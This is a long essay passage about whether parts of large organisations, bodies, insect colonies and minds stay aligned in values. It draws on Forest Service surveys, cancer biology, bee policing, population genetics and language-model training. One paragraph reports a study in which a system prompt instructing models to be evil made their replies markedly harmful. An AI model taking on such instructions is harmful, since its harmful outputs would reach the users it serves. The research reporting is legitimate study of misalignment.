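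That last observation is the best evidence in the book for shared values. Rules and inspections can make people with different aims behave alike, so obedience under inspection reveals little about what a ranger wants. Rangers reveal more when they believe a choice is theirs and make the one head office would have made. But Kaufman's rangers knew that someone would read their diaries, so it is hard to say how much of the agreement came from conviction.

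Fleischman (2017), in *Questioning Kaufman*, argues that the means of control alone cannot explain the result. He compares Kaufman's Forest Service with two organisations that have similar structures but perform worse: the Forest Service of recent years and the forest departments of India. He attributes the difference to politics, including how far the public agrees on an agency's goals and how much corruption surrounds it. Kaufman replied that he had not ignored politics, since the first half of his book includes political pressures on rangers. Fleischman's comparison still weakens any claim that manuals, transfers and training would hold an organisation together anywhere. In the 1950s the agency faced little criticism from the public or Congress, which would have made it easier to keep rangers loyal to its goals.

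### New laws and new professions

From the late 1960s, environmental groups accused the Forest Service of caring too much about timber and grazing and too little about wildlife, wilderness and recreation. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required the agency to study the environmental effects of its plans and to involve the public. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 added detailed standards for managing the forests. To do this work, the agency had to hire wildlife biologists, archaeologists and economists. Tipple and Wellman (1991), in *Kaufman, Herbert Forest Ranger 30 Years Later*, describe how these changes opened a relatively closed system.

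If the rangers' shared values depended on a shared background, those values should now have split. In 1990, Brown and Harris tested for a change by repeating 13 questions from a 1981 survey. The 1981 survey had answers from 400 rangers and 57 forest supervisors, and theirs had answers from 246 rangers and 70 supervisors. On a scale from 1 (favourable) to 5 (unfavourable), the rangers' average view of increased wood production went from 2.35 to 3.91, and their view of more livestock grazing went from 2.23 to 3.06. When asked to place themselves on a seven-point scale between protecting the environment and economic growth, they moved from 4.70 to 2.57, towards protection.

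These are large changes for nine years, but rangers and supervisors changed together. Brown and Harris found no statistically significant difference between the two ranks on any of the 13 questions in either year. With only 57 supervisors in one year and 70 in the other, they could have missed small differences, but a large one would probably have shown up.

The agency's line officers therefore behaved much like the thousand copies who all grow cautious at once. Their values changed with experience, and they had enough experience in common to change in the same direction. New recruits can't account for all of the change, because the average ranger in 1990 had served for 20.5 years, and many had already been in the agency when the first survey took place.

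Brown and Harris compared ranks and years but not regions, and this omission matters for Hanson's argument. The values of rangers in timber country might have changed less than those of rangers near large cities, and a national average would not show the difference.

It is harder to decide whether the change was drift. Timber had been the agency's leading concern since the Second World War, and a forester of 1950 who valued timber for its own sake would have been dismayed by the change. But the agency was founded to provide the greatest good for the greatest number in the long run. If someone with that value learns that most Americans now want hiking trails more than timber, they have good reason to change policy without changing values. The survey questions about wood and grazing can't distinguish a change in values from a change in policy alone, because they cover what officers favour but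 not why. The question about protecting nature for its own sake comes closer to measuring a value, and the rangers' answers to it changed too.

*Line Officers' Views on Stated USDA Forest Service Values* (Kennedy, Haynes and Zhou, 2005) compares a 1989 survey of line officers with one that 229 officers answered for a conference in January 2004. By then the officers were a much more mixed group. Women made up 5 per cent of forest supervisors in 1989 and about 35 per cent of the officers in the later survey. The share who had started out as foresters fell from 48 to 32 per cent. Yet the officers' own ratings of timber, grazing, water, wildlife and recreation moved by at most about half a point on a ten-point scale.

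The officers' estimate of how much the *agency* valued timber fell from 9.1 to 7.2, the largest change in any rating. In 1989 they had thought the agency cared far more about timber than they did. By 2004 the gap was much smaller, and 78 per cent of them agreed strongly or moderately that their values were very similar to the agency's. Six per cent disagreed, down from 15 per cent in 1989. As the two converged, the agency's values seem to have changed at least as much as the officers' did.

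### Where the agency did divide

According to Apple, only one employee in 35 was a line officer. In an agency of about 30,000 people, that is roughly 860. The other employees had been through less of the selection and promotion that Kaufman described.

Researchers have used one set of eight questions since about 1970 to measure how strongly employees identify with the Forest Service. The questions cover matters such as pride in working there and satisfaction with one's career. Scores run from 1 to 7, and a low score means strong identification. Kennedy and colleagues collected the results:

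| Survey | District rangers | District staff | Regional staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 (one region only) | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.15 |
| 1984 | 2.06 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| 1989 | 2.41 | 3.22 | 2.99 |
| 2004 | 1.85 | not surveyed | not surveyed |

Identification weakened in every group between 1970 and 1989, and the gap between rangers and the staff who worked in their districts grew from about 0.2 points to 0.8. The exact figures deserve little weight because the early samples were small and the first came from one region, but the direction is the same in each column. Pride in an employer also differs somewhat from sharing its aims. A biologist who thinks the agency cuts too many trees may score low because she still holds the aims it professes.

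Apple reports that entry-level biologists had more trouble than foresters in reconciling loyalty to their profession with loyalty to the agency, and that colleagues sometimes took their objections for disloyalty. Bullis compared foresters, engineers and biologists in the Forest Service and found that professional identity influenced how they made decisions. A profession has its own schools and standards, and its members keep in touch wherever they work, so it can keep their values steady against pressure from an employer, just as the Forest Service kept its rangers' values steady against pressure from ranchers.

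But the professions did not divide the agency into groups with opposite goals. In a 1996 study that Apple describes, more than 70 per cent of line officers, and a similar share of staff, wanted the forests to serve recreation, water or wildlife first. Most employees thought the agency still put timber first. The sharper division was between what most employees wanted and what the agency did, which was partly due to Congress setting and funding the timber targets.

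Some employees dissented openly. In 1989 a group of them founded an association to press for environmental reform. An earlier team of researchers had expected the agency to crush the movement, but line officers' own views moved some way towards it. *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves* (O'Leary, 2009) describes how Claude Ferguson, a Forest Service official, turned against the agency over off-road vehicles in the Hoosier National Forest. O'Leary calls him a guerrilla and presents him as a man who loved the organisation he was fighting. To headquarters, a dissenter like Ferguson looks like a part that has drifted, though he may think that headquarters is what drifted.

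### Size, distance and the price of agreement

Forest Service rangers worked hundreds of miles apart, under steady local pressure, and still agreed remarkably closely with one another and with their superiors. This doesn't fit the simplest reading of Hanson's pattern, that large organisations can't share values well. Distance and different surroundings are evidently not enough to make a group's values diverge within a working lifetime.

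A weaker reading is still possible, because the agency is closer in size to a firm than to a nation, and Hanson already expected firms to be more united than nations. The agreement was also strongest in a core of fewer than a thousand people whom the agency had chosen, trained and moved around for decades. Someone had to write the manual, read the diaries, carry out the inspections and pay for families to move house. Some writers expect that a company staffed by copies of one AI would avoid most of this work and expense, but for human organisations it supports Hanson's suspicion that finding and correcting differences takes a lot of work and money.

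The agency's internal agreement also made it less flexible. Kaufman warned in 1960 that an organisation with so much consensus might have trouble adapting to change, and in his 2017 reply he wrote that the concern had proved justified. In the 2004 survey, 68 per cent of line officers put innovation and risk-taking among the qualities that the agency rewarded least. Hanson similarly objected that breeding for loyalty, as in Shulman's scheme, would reduce mental agility. The survey records only what officers believed about rewards, but it suggests that a related problem can arise without breeding.

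### Executives who saw their own department's problem

The parts of an organisation can differ in ways that look like differences in values but aren't. In 1958 DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave 23 executives from one manufacturing company a long description of a steel firm and asked each of them to name its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives named a problem with how the firm was organised, compared with four of the other 18. If department had made no difference, the chance of at least five of the six sales executives naming sales would have been about 3%.

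*Barriers to Accurate Social Perception*, from the textbook publisher OpenStax, uses the experiment to illustrate *selective perception*, the tendency to screen out some information and concentrate on what one's own experience makes prominent. Later attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results. Walsh, in *Selectivity and selective perception*, measured managers' whole work histories and how they organised their beliefs, and concluded that they were not the narrow thinkers earlier work had suggested. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, studied top executives in their own organisations rather than in a classroom. The department where the executives had made their careers had no effect on which changes in the outside world they noticed.

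In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) then repeated both the original experiment and Walsh's, and traced the disagreement largely to procedure. Managers saw a wider range of problems when the experimenters encouraged them to name more. Where experience did matter, it was mostly associated with not mentioning certain problems. On this evidence, a career in sales may make someone miss other problems more than it makes them see sales problems everywhere.

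This looks much more like a difference in attention than in values. The executives didn't work for the steel firm, so none of them could win a bigger budget for a department by naming its problem. Dearborn and Simon had also asked them to consider the company as a whole. And if a sales manager cared only about sales, being asked to list more problems should not have broadened the manager's view so easily.

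The experiment can't rule out the influence of values, because which problem people call "most important" depends on both what they notice and what they care about. In a cleaner test, every executive would divide a budget among the same list of problems, with agreed estimates of what fixing each one would cost and achieve. Any remaining disagreement would be much harder to attribute to differences in attention.

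Selective attention can still cause values to drift over time. A manager who notices only sales problems will spend years learning about sales and little else, and may end up valuing sales for their own sake, as the relief agency's northern branch came to value wells.

### One goal, two rangers and no radio

Even people who notice everything in front of them can fail to coordinate if they see different things. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed *team theory* to study this problem. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different things and may act on different information. The theory covers who in the group should know what, who should decide what, and which rules the members should follow. Any failure in such a team must have a cause other than incentives because, as Groves points out, its members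 have no conflict of interest.

Suppose one ranger looks after the north half of a forest and another looks after the south half. Each has one crew, and it takes both crews to put out a fire. On any night each half has a 50 per cent chance of a fire, whatever happens in the other half. Each ranger can see only their own half, and they have no radio. Both want to put out as many fires as possible.

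If each crew always stays in its own half, the rangers never put out a fire. They do better if each crew follows the rule "fight the fire in your own half if there is one, and otherwise help in the other half". When only one half is burning, both crews fight that fire and put it out. When both halves are burning, each crew stays in its own half and both fires spread. Of the four equally likely kinds of night, the rangers succeed on two, fail on one, and have nothing to do on the other.

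No rule can do better without communication. To succeed when only the north burns, the north ranger has to stay at home after seeing a fire, and the south ranger has to do the same for the south. When both see fires, they therefore both stay at home, apart. With a radio, they could agree to save the north first, and would put out a fire on three of the four kinds of night. That is one more fire put out every four nights, on average, and the rangers should buy the radio if that is worth more than its price.

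Radner (1989) observes in *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory* that in all but the smallest organisations, no one person has all the relevant information, however centralised the organisation is. The case of the two fires is a small example of this. The example also supports Hanson's remark that parts with perfectly matching values may coordinate badly, because identical copies of one loyal ranger would also lose both fires if they had no radio.

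After a night with fires in both halves of the forest, an inspector who read the two diaries would find that each ranger had guarded one half and let the other burn. It would look as though each had come to care only about their own half. To find out, the inspector could check whether the south ranger went to help on nights when only the north burned, since a ranger who cared only about the south would have stayed at home. The agency could also buy the radio. If the south ranger heard about a northern fire, knew the agreement and still stayed at home, the inspector would have much better grounds for suspecting a difference in values.

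Some of the disagreements in the 2004 survey could be of the same kind. About three-quarters of the officers thought the agency should reward care for ecosystems. However, 67 per cent of the most senior officials ranked it among the top six qualities the agency actually rewarded, compared with only 23 per cent of district rangers. The sample included just 18 senior officials, but the gap is wide, and it concerns a fact about promotions. A ranger who believes that caring for the land will not help a career may give it less time than the Chief would like, even if both want the same thing for the forest.

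## Cells in a body and workers in a bee colony

The cells of a body and the workers of a honeybee colony start out much more alike than the strangers the Forest Service had to train until they agreed. The cells and the bees each inherit the same or similar genes before taking up different work. A liver cell and a nerve cell in one person carry nearly identical DNA but use different parts of it. This is about as close as nature comes to Hanson's "relatively small static file", because every part has a copy that stays largely the same while the part specialises.

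Genes and cells don't want anything. When biologists say that a gene has an *interest* in some outcome, they mean only that the outcome would leave more copies of the gene in later generations. A cancer cell's descendants become more common because it divides when its neighbours don't, not because it has a goal that they lack.

Some of this also applies to organisations and minds. Their parts may start with common instructions, changes arise in single parts, and a change that leads to more copying will spread unless something stops it. Biology can therefore show how fast differences build up and which ones a large system doesn't need to correct. But a ranger's work may well change what the ranger values, whereas a liver cell's work doesn't change its genes to suit the liver. Natural selection also acts only on differences that affect copying, so cells are a poor guide to changes that don't,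 such as a change in a company's values that has no effect on how many branches it opens.

### Why cells from one egg cooperate

Skin, liver and nerve cells die with the body, and only eggs and sperm pass genes on to a child. But the eggs or sperm carry the same genes as the skin, since all descend from one fertilised egg. A gene that makes skin cells stop dividing on schedule, and so keeps the body alive, leaves more copies than a gene that makes them divide without limit. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* states the general rule that members of a group have some potential for conflict unless they are clones.

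Starting from a single cell also limits how long differences between cells can last. A mutant skin cell may leave millions of descendants, but they all die with the body, and the next generation begins from one cell again. This restart is a biological counterpart to resetting an emulation to a saved state.

It has the same weakness, because the saved state can change. *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease* (Pan, Maslov and Vijg, 2026) reports that each newborn has about 60 new mutations, mostly from the father's sperm. Sperm gain only about 2.5 mutations a year, against about 51 in the lining of the colon, so the cells that start the next body change far more slowly than the cells that do the daily work. Even so, some mutations spread among the cells that make sperm. *Article Watch* (Slaughter, 2026) lists a 2025 study by Neville and colleagues that found extensive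 selection of this kind.

### How fast the copies diverge

The cells of a body begin to differ genetically at the first division of the fertilised egg. In *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development*, Yoshida (2026) reports that this division adds between 2.4 and 3.8 mutations per cell and that later divisions add about one each. Mutations then accumulate steadily with age. In *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025) measured about 23 single-letter DNA changes per cell per year in the lining of the mouth.

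Yoshida collects rates for other tissues and notes how often mutant *clones* spread there. A clone is all the cells descended from one cell.

| Tissue | New single-letter mutations per cell per year | Spread of mutant clones |
|---|---|---|
| Blood stem cells | 14–17 | common |
| Nerve cells | 17 | uncommon |
| Breast | 19.5 | common |
| Liver | 33 | uncommon |
| Oesophagus | 41.5 | common |
| Colon | 43.6 | uncommon |

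The mutation rate in a tissue is a poor guide to how widely mutants spread. Colon cells mutate almost three times as fast as blood stem cells, yet mutant clones spread much more often in blood. Yoshida attributes this to the shape of the tissue. The lining of the colon is made of tiny pits called crypts, each descended from one stem cell, and a mutant rarely spreads beyond its crypt. In blood, a mutant clone can grow throughout the body. Similarly, an organisation that keeps its branches well separated might have many altered branches, but the changes would rarely spread across a whole region.

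All these rates are low compared with the rate of damage to DNA. Pan and colleagues put one common kind, the loss of single bases from the DNA strand, at about 10,500 per cell per day, or nearly four million a year. Even if all 51 yearly mutations in the colon came from such losses, cells would have left fewer than one in 70,000 unrepaired. The genome stays nearly static only because cells constantly repair it. Shulman's critics worried about the resources needed to find and remove differences in values, but maintaining a file that needed this much correction would also take resources.

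Surroundings also affect how fast cells mutate. Pan and colleagues cite a rate of about 28 mutations a year in the airway cells of non-smokers and 91 in those of smokers.

### From one mutation to a cancer

Most mutations make no difference to growth. A *driver mutation* gives the cells that carry it an advantage over their neighbours, so that their share of the tissue grows. Pan and colleagues credit Nowell with showing, in 1976, how repeated rounds of mutation and selection can produce a cancer:

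1. A cell acquires a driver mutation.
2. Its descendants multiply, which makes it more likely that one of them will acquire a second driver.
3. The cells with both drivers spread further, and the process repeats.
4. After enough rounds, a line of cells may escape the body's limits on growth and invade other tissues.

Cancer usually takes a long time to develop. In one group of blood cancers, Yoshida reports an average of about 30 years between the first driver mutation and the disease. The same process inspired Millidge's forecast of "mind cancer" in very large minds.

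The body has several defences against mutations. Repair prevents most of them. Cells with large rearrangements of their DNA often die by *apoptosis*, a built-in self-destruct process. Lawson and colleagues found signs that cells with smaller faults are also lost. In 17 genes that cells need to survive, mutations that cut the gene's product short were about 31 per cent rarer than expected by chance, presumably because many of the cells carrying them had died out.

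Mutant cells can help defend the body against a tumour that has begun to grow. In mice given a chemical found in tobacco smoke, neighbouring mutant clones crowded out most newly formed tumours of the oesophagus, according to the review *The Molecular Characterization of Genetic Abnormalities in Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma*.

### Clones that do no harm

Ordinary sequencing misses mutations carried by fewer than about one cell in a hundred. Lawson and colleagues used a method that reads single DNA molecules accurately enough to find much rarer ones. They applied it to cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers aged 21 to 91 and found about 62,000 driver mutations. In older people, between 10 and 20 per cent of the cheek cells carried one. Most of the clones were microscopic.

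Lawson and colleagues compared healthy cheeks with cancers of the head and neck to see which clones might be dangerous. A mutation that doesn't affect a cell's chance of becoming cancerous should be about as common in cancers as in healthy cells. Mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* come close to this pattern. About 10 per cent of cheek cells in people aged 65 to 85 carried a *NOTCH1* driver mutation, and 16 per cent of the cancers had a mutation in the gene. For another gene, *TP53*, the figures were 3 per cent and 69 per cent. The *TP53* clones therefore look more dangerous than the *NOTCH1* clones, which seem mostly harmless.

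Favoured mutant clones cover less than a tenth of the lining of the oesophagus in people in their twenties and as much as 80 per cent after the age of 60, according to the review *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*. In *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023) examined 86 samples from six people aged 43 to 78 and found *NOTCH1* mutations in 81 per cent of the samples. Under the microscope, they could not tell areas with a working *NOTCH1* gene from areas without one.

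They then used mice to study how the mutants spread. Cells in the bottom layer of the lining divide, and their daughters either stay there and keep dividing or mature, move to the surface and fall away. Slightly more of the mutant cells' daughters stayed in the bottom layer, though the mutants divided no faster than normal cells. When the mutants lacked both copies of the gene, normal cells next to them also matured and left sooner. In the model Abby and colleagues fitted to their data, a mutant clone grows until it meets others of similar fitness, and then loses its advantage.

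Deleting the gene also slowed the growth of tumours in the mice. The review *Cell competition* describes a more complete takeover, in which cells with a related genetic change replaced the whole lining of the mouse oesophagus. A year or more later, the mice were healthy and had no tumours there.

These clones can make up most of the tissue, unlike dissenters who are tolerated because they are too few or too weak to matter. The body survives them because the altered cells still work as a lining and stop growing when they run out of space. A federation whose rebels double every month is in much more danger, but only if nothing limits their growth or they stop doing their jobs. The number of altered parts is therefore a poor measure of the danger, and a federation would also need to know how those parts had changed.

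Harmless clones and early cancers can look alike for decades. Yoshida cites an estimate that 0.5 to 1 per cent of people with detectable mutant clones in their blood develop a blood cancer each year, which comes to roughly 5 to 10 per cent over ten years. The gene involved gives some indication of the risk, but Yoshida writes that it remains unclear why so few clones become cancers.

### Worker bees and other workers' eggs

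Workers in a honeybee colony are sisters or half-sisters, not clones, so their evolutionary interests differ more than those of cells in a body. Workers can't mate, but they have ovaries. As *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) explains, a bee's fertilised eggs develop into females and unfertilised eggs into males. A worker can therefore still have sons.

Biologists measure the conflict by *relatedness*. A worker's relatedness to another bee is the chance that a gene picked at random from her has a copy, through common descent, in that bee. It is 1/2 for her own son and 1/4 for her brother, the queen's son. For a sister's son, it depends on whether the two sisters have the same father. A male bee has only one set of genes and passes all of it to each daughter, so full sisters are unusually close, at 3/4. A worker's relatedness is therefore 3/8 to a full sister's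 son, but only 1/8 to a half-sister's son.

If a queen mates with *n* males who father equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

1/8 + 1/(4*n*)

If all the workers in a colony have the same father, a worker's relatedness to a sister's son is 3/8, compared with 1/4 to a brother. With two fathers the figures are equal, and with ten fathers her relatedness to a nephew is only 0.15. Honeybee colonies usually have between 10 and 20 fathers. A worker therefore passes on the most copies of her genes if she lays eggs herself and removes the eggs of other workers, a form of *worker policing*, so that the colony raises her brothers instead of her nephews.

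*Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* found that workers were too closely related for relatedness alone to favour policing, and that about 85 per cent of males were workers' sons. This fits the theory that relatedness explains policing, but relatedness may not be the main cause. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* suggests a neglected alternative, that laying workers make the colony less efficient. If so, selection could favour policing even among full sisters, because a colony that wastes less work raises more young.

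Entomologists have measured how much conflict goes unseen in a bee colony because of policing. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used four colonies in which an enzyme marker distinguished most of the workers' eggs from the queen's. Of the 413 male eggs he collected within two hours of laying, 8 could not have been the queen's, compared with only 4 of the 1,549 he collected after a night. The difference suggested that workers had been removing other workers' eggs overnight.

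Visscher put 92 worker-laid eggs into two of the colonies and counted the survivors every 15 minutes. The workers removed them at about 2.6 per cent a minute, so half were gone in under half an hour. Using that rate, he estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs. Yet only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son. In *Male Production*, Ratnieks traces this figure to an earlier study in which Visscher screened thousands of males by a colour marker. Together, the two figures imply that a worker's egg is about 75 times less likely than a queen's male egg to produce an adult.

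The 7 per cent figure is a rough estimate based on only 12 identifiable eggs, and anything from about 4 to 14 per cent would fit the data. The rate of removal must also slow later, because at 2.6 per cent a minute no worker's egg would survive the three days it takes to hatch. But the gap between eggs and adults is too large for these uncertainties to explain.

A few workers lay eggs, perhaps three or four in a colony of 35,000, but their sisters remove the eggs. A count of adult males alone would therefore suggest that workers had almost no tendency to reproduce. Kaufman's rangers, who also worked under inspection, presented a similar problem. The bees' solution is narrower than anything Shulman proposed for emulations. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* notes that workers in social insect colonies remove eggs and may also attack sisters whose ovaries are developing. In both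 cases they respond to signs of reproduction, at or just before the point of copying. A large mind that controlled all copying could stop disloyal parts from multiplying without reading their values, but it would still have to tolerate whatever those parts did in the meantime.

### When mixing keeps a population alike

Policing removes differences after they have appeared. Migration can also keep separated populations alike, and population geneticists have a simple model of how much migration this takes. *Evolution of polygenic traits under global vs local adaptation* (Yeaman 2022) credits the model to Haldane and Wright, who published it around 1930.

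Suppose that conditions on an island favour one inherited variant, while everyone on the mainland carries another. For every 100 offspring that an islander with the local variant leaves, one with the mainland variant leaves 95. The local advantage, *s*, is then 0.05. (This is not the *s* in the earlier formula for the gap in values.) In each generation, newcomers from the mainland also replace a fraction *m* of the islanders. If *p* is the share of islanders with the local variant, its share one generation later is

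(1 − *m*) × *p* / (1 − *s*(1 − *p*))

Dividing by the last term gives the effect of selection, and multiplying by 1 − *m* gives the effect of the newcomers. The two cancel out when

*p* = 1 − *m*/*s*

If newcomers replace 1 per cent of the islanders in each generation, the local variant settles at 1 − 0.01/0.05, or 80 per cent. Each generation, selection then raises its share to 80.8 per cent, and the newcomers bring it back to 80. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) has a version for organisms with two copies of each gene, which gives 79 per cent.

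If newcomers replace 5 per cent, the formula gives zero, and the local variant eventually disappears even though it still suits the island better. This happens slowly when *m* and *s* are exactly equal. If everyone on the island began with the local variant, 16 per cent of its people would still have it after 100 generations.

The island is partly independent of the mainland at both rates of migration, but it stays mostly different at the lower rate and becomes the same at the higher one. Whether the parts diverge depends on how strongly local conditions favour a difference and how quickly mixing removes it.

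The average migration rate doesn't fully predict the result either. Masoumi, Kaveh and Ejtehadi (2026), in *Effects of Periodic Migration on Selection in Subdivided Populations*, modelled two habitats that favour opposite variants and varied the timing of migration while keeping its average rate constant. Periodic migration generally brought the two variants closer to equal numbers overall than steady migration did. The effect was strongest when migration in one direction peaked as migration in the other stopped.

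Local differences also withstand migration better when selection acts on them together. Suppose the same advantage of 0.05 comes from ten genes that contribute 0.005 each. With *m* at 0.01, migration would overwhelm any one of them alone. Yeaman explains that genes close together on a chromosome can act like one large gene, because offspring tend to inherit them as a set. Even when the genes are not close together, newcomers who carry many unsuitable variants leave fewer descendants, so selection removes those variants together. In *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations*, this kept local variants common as migration rose, until migration passed a critical rate and the local variants collapsed. A local culture whose habits support one another might likewise resist outsiders up to a point and then collapse suddenly.

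In all these models, mixing moves the trait itself. A newcomer to the island carries the mainland variant and passes it on, rather than bringing news of how people live on the mainland. The closest equivalent in the Forest Service is a transfer or a new recruit, and nothing in the models corresponds to the radio in the example of the two fires. So the formula doesn't support the claim that sharing information would keep the values of a large mind's parts from diverging.

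Its sharp threshold may not carry over even to transfers. The local variant spreads only by having descendants, so once it is rare there is little left to spread. Local values can behave like this if rangers pick them up from one another. But suppose the work itself produces them, so that each year 5 per cent of the rangers who still share head office's values adopt local ones, whatever their colleagues think. Head office then replaces a fraction of all its rangers with fresh ones. These rates are invented, but the result is very different:

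| Share replaced each year or generation | Local variant on the island | Local values among the rangers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 83% |
| 5% | 0% | 49% |
| 31% | 0% | 10% |

When the work itself changes people, newcomers start to change as soon as they arrive, so mixing can't remove local values entirely unless everyone is replaced. To limit local values to a tenth of its rangers, head office would have to replace each ranger about every three years.

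## Language models: whether a value can be changed on its own

Cells carry their shared instructions in a separate molecule, but language models have nothing like it. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. It writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Researchers can copy a model exactly, retrain the copy and inspect every number in it, so they can test Hanson's doubt that values are separable by experiment. Nobody can do this with an emulation or a forest ranger.

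### One set of parameters for everything

Training starts from random parameters. A program shows the model a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to the word that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Over an enormous amount of text, the model learns grammar, chemistry and social behaviour such as flattery. Developers try to instil values in the next stage, when they train the model on examples of good answers or reward answers that graders prefer. This stage adjusts the same parameters as the first, with none set aside for values.

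The activity inside a running model is no easier to separate into distinct concepts. As the model reads, each artificial neuron takes on a number, called its *activation*. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how researchers hoped to find one neuron for each concept but found that concepts were combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". This lets tens of thousands of neurons represent millions of concepts, but altering neuron 1 alters both "cat" and "chair". Different teams that mapped the same model in this way also reported different results.

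The *system prompt*, a text that an operator places in front of every conversation, is a partial exception. It is about as close to Hanson's small static file as anything in AI. An operator can read it, copy it to a million conversations and replace it without changing the model's parameters. It can also change a model's behavior in many situations. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell four models to be evil. Across about 2,000 everyday prompts, the replies averaged 50 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 100. But the model interprets the system prompt with its parameters, as the relief agency's branches interpreted "prevent deaths from cholera" with concepts from their own experience. If further training changes the parameters, the model may interpret the same prompt differently.

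### Aims spread through a mind

Some writers think that minds in general, or at least human ones, could not keep their values in one place. According to the theory of *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and it produces action by predicting a desirable state, such as a full stomach, and moving the body until the prediction comes true. On this theory, a want is a prediction that the brain acts to fulfil instead of revising. Wants affect the world only through the brain's models of the world, which also hold its beliefs.

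The theory makes some ordinary cases hard to classify. Suppose a student firmly expects to fail an exam, so she stops studying and fails. Her expectation looks like a belief, but it steered her behaviour much as a goal would have. Anyone trying to copy her goals without her beliefs would have to decide which it was. But the theory is a hypothesis about brains and doesn't automatically apply to language models. In its first stage of training, a model adjusts its predictions to fit the text and can't change the text to fit its predictions.

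Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, similarly concludes from everyday examples that part of a value lies in what looks like mere skill. A friendship consists partly of noticing the friend across a street more readily than one would an acquaintance, and of activities that go better when the friend is there. These habits can revive the friendship after the two have drifted apart. Someone who lost every memory and habit connected with the friend might still feel a burst of warmth on meeting them, but it might soon fade, because nothing would draw the two back into their old ways. Even a liking for blueberries depends on knowing what blueberries are, which people learn by seeing and handling them.

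Benson-Tilsen calls such values *diasystemic*, meaning that they run across the other parts of a mind rather than forming a separate part. The claim is firm only for humans as they are now. The essay's answer to whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate is "Maybe!" Benson-Tilsen also allows that a trusted written note saying that so-and-so is a good friend could do part of what such a value does.

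The essay's contrasting case is a commitment to parliamentary government, which is more separate from the rest of a mind. It bears on every budget and law, but only by requiring that a parliament decide them. That separateness makes it seem promising to copy to every branch of a large mind, but the procedure has to keep up with new ways of thinking, because a parliament that can't understand a new technology will lose power to whoever can. Each branch would therefore be copying something that has to keep adapting, which is not what Hanson meant by static.

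These examples are mostly about where a value is stored. A neighbour could still notice the friendship by watching, and a quarrel could end it without affecting anyone's eyesight. Likewise, a value spread through the whole mind may be readable, and may even be changeable if something reaches every place it is stored.

*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, a 2016 essay, argues that values and models of the world are physically the same material in a neural network, and that this entanglement helps people survive a collapse of their worldview. A believer who loses her faith rarely stops caring about everything, because different parts of her mind adapt in different ways and then settle their conflicts. The essay concludes that any mind able to do pioneering science must be open to value drift. That goes too far, since the way humans cope need not be the only way. But the argument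 does suggest that if values are kept in a perfectly fixed file, its words may stop referring to anything when the science changes.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's values. Where a mind keeps its values therefore matters more than it would if anyone could infer them from its behaviour.

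They divide an agent into a *reward function*, which gives a score to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into actions. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including false beliefs, biases and plain confusion. The agent's *policy* is the full list of what it does in every situation. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and π the policy, then

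*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees π and would like to know *R*. Take the relief agency's northern branch, which chose the plan with more wells over the plan that would prevent more deaths. Many combinations of aim and reasoning predict that choice:

| What the branch wants | How it chooses | Plan it chooses now | Plan it chooses once someone corrects its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many wells as possible | Picks the plan that serves its aim best | Wells | Wells |
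| As few wells as possible | Picks the plan that serves its aim worst | Wells | Lives |
| To save lives | Misreads the figures on deaths | Wells | Lives |
| Nothing | Signs the wells plan whatever its aim | Wells | No preference |

The general proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Paired with this planner, any reward function fits everything the observer has seen. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even when the observer knows the complete policy.

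Most people would reply that some of these readings are silly and that an observer should prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this as well, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour together reproduce the policy, so they can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. "Wants nothing and just does this" is the policy plus a few lines of program. It is therefore about as simple as a reading can be.
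3. Someone can reverse both halves of a sensible reading, as in the second row of the table, by adding two minus signs. The reversed version is about as simple as the original.
4. A sensible reading of a human being has to contain a great deal more. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state the size of that bias, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

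A preference for simplicity therefore favours the silly readings. The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. One is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for centuries without finding one.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can separate them, and a scientist can use either one to predict. Similarly, an employer who knew what a copy would do in every situation wouldn't need to worry about which values it had. The last column of the table shows when the difference starts to matter. Separable values were supposed to let head office improve the branch's reasoning and leave its aim alone, but after that change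 the branch will act quite differently depending on which reading was right.

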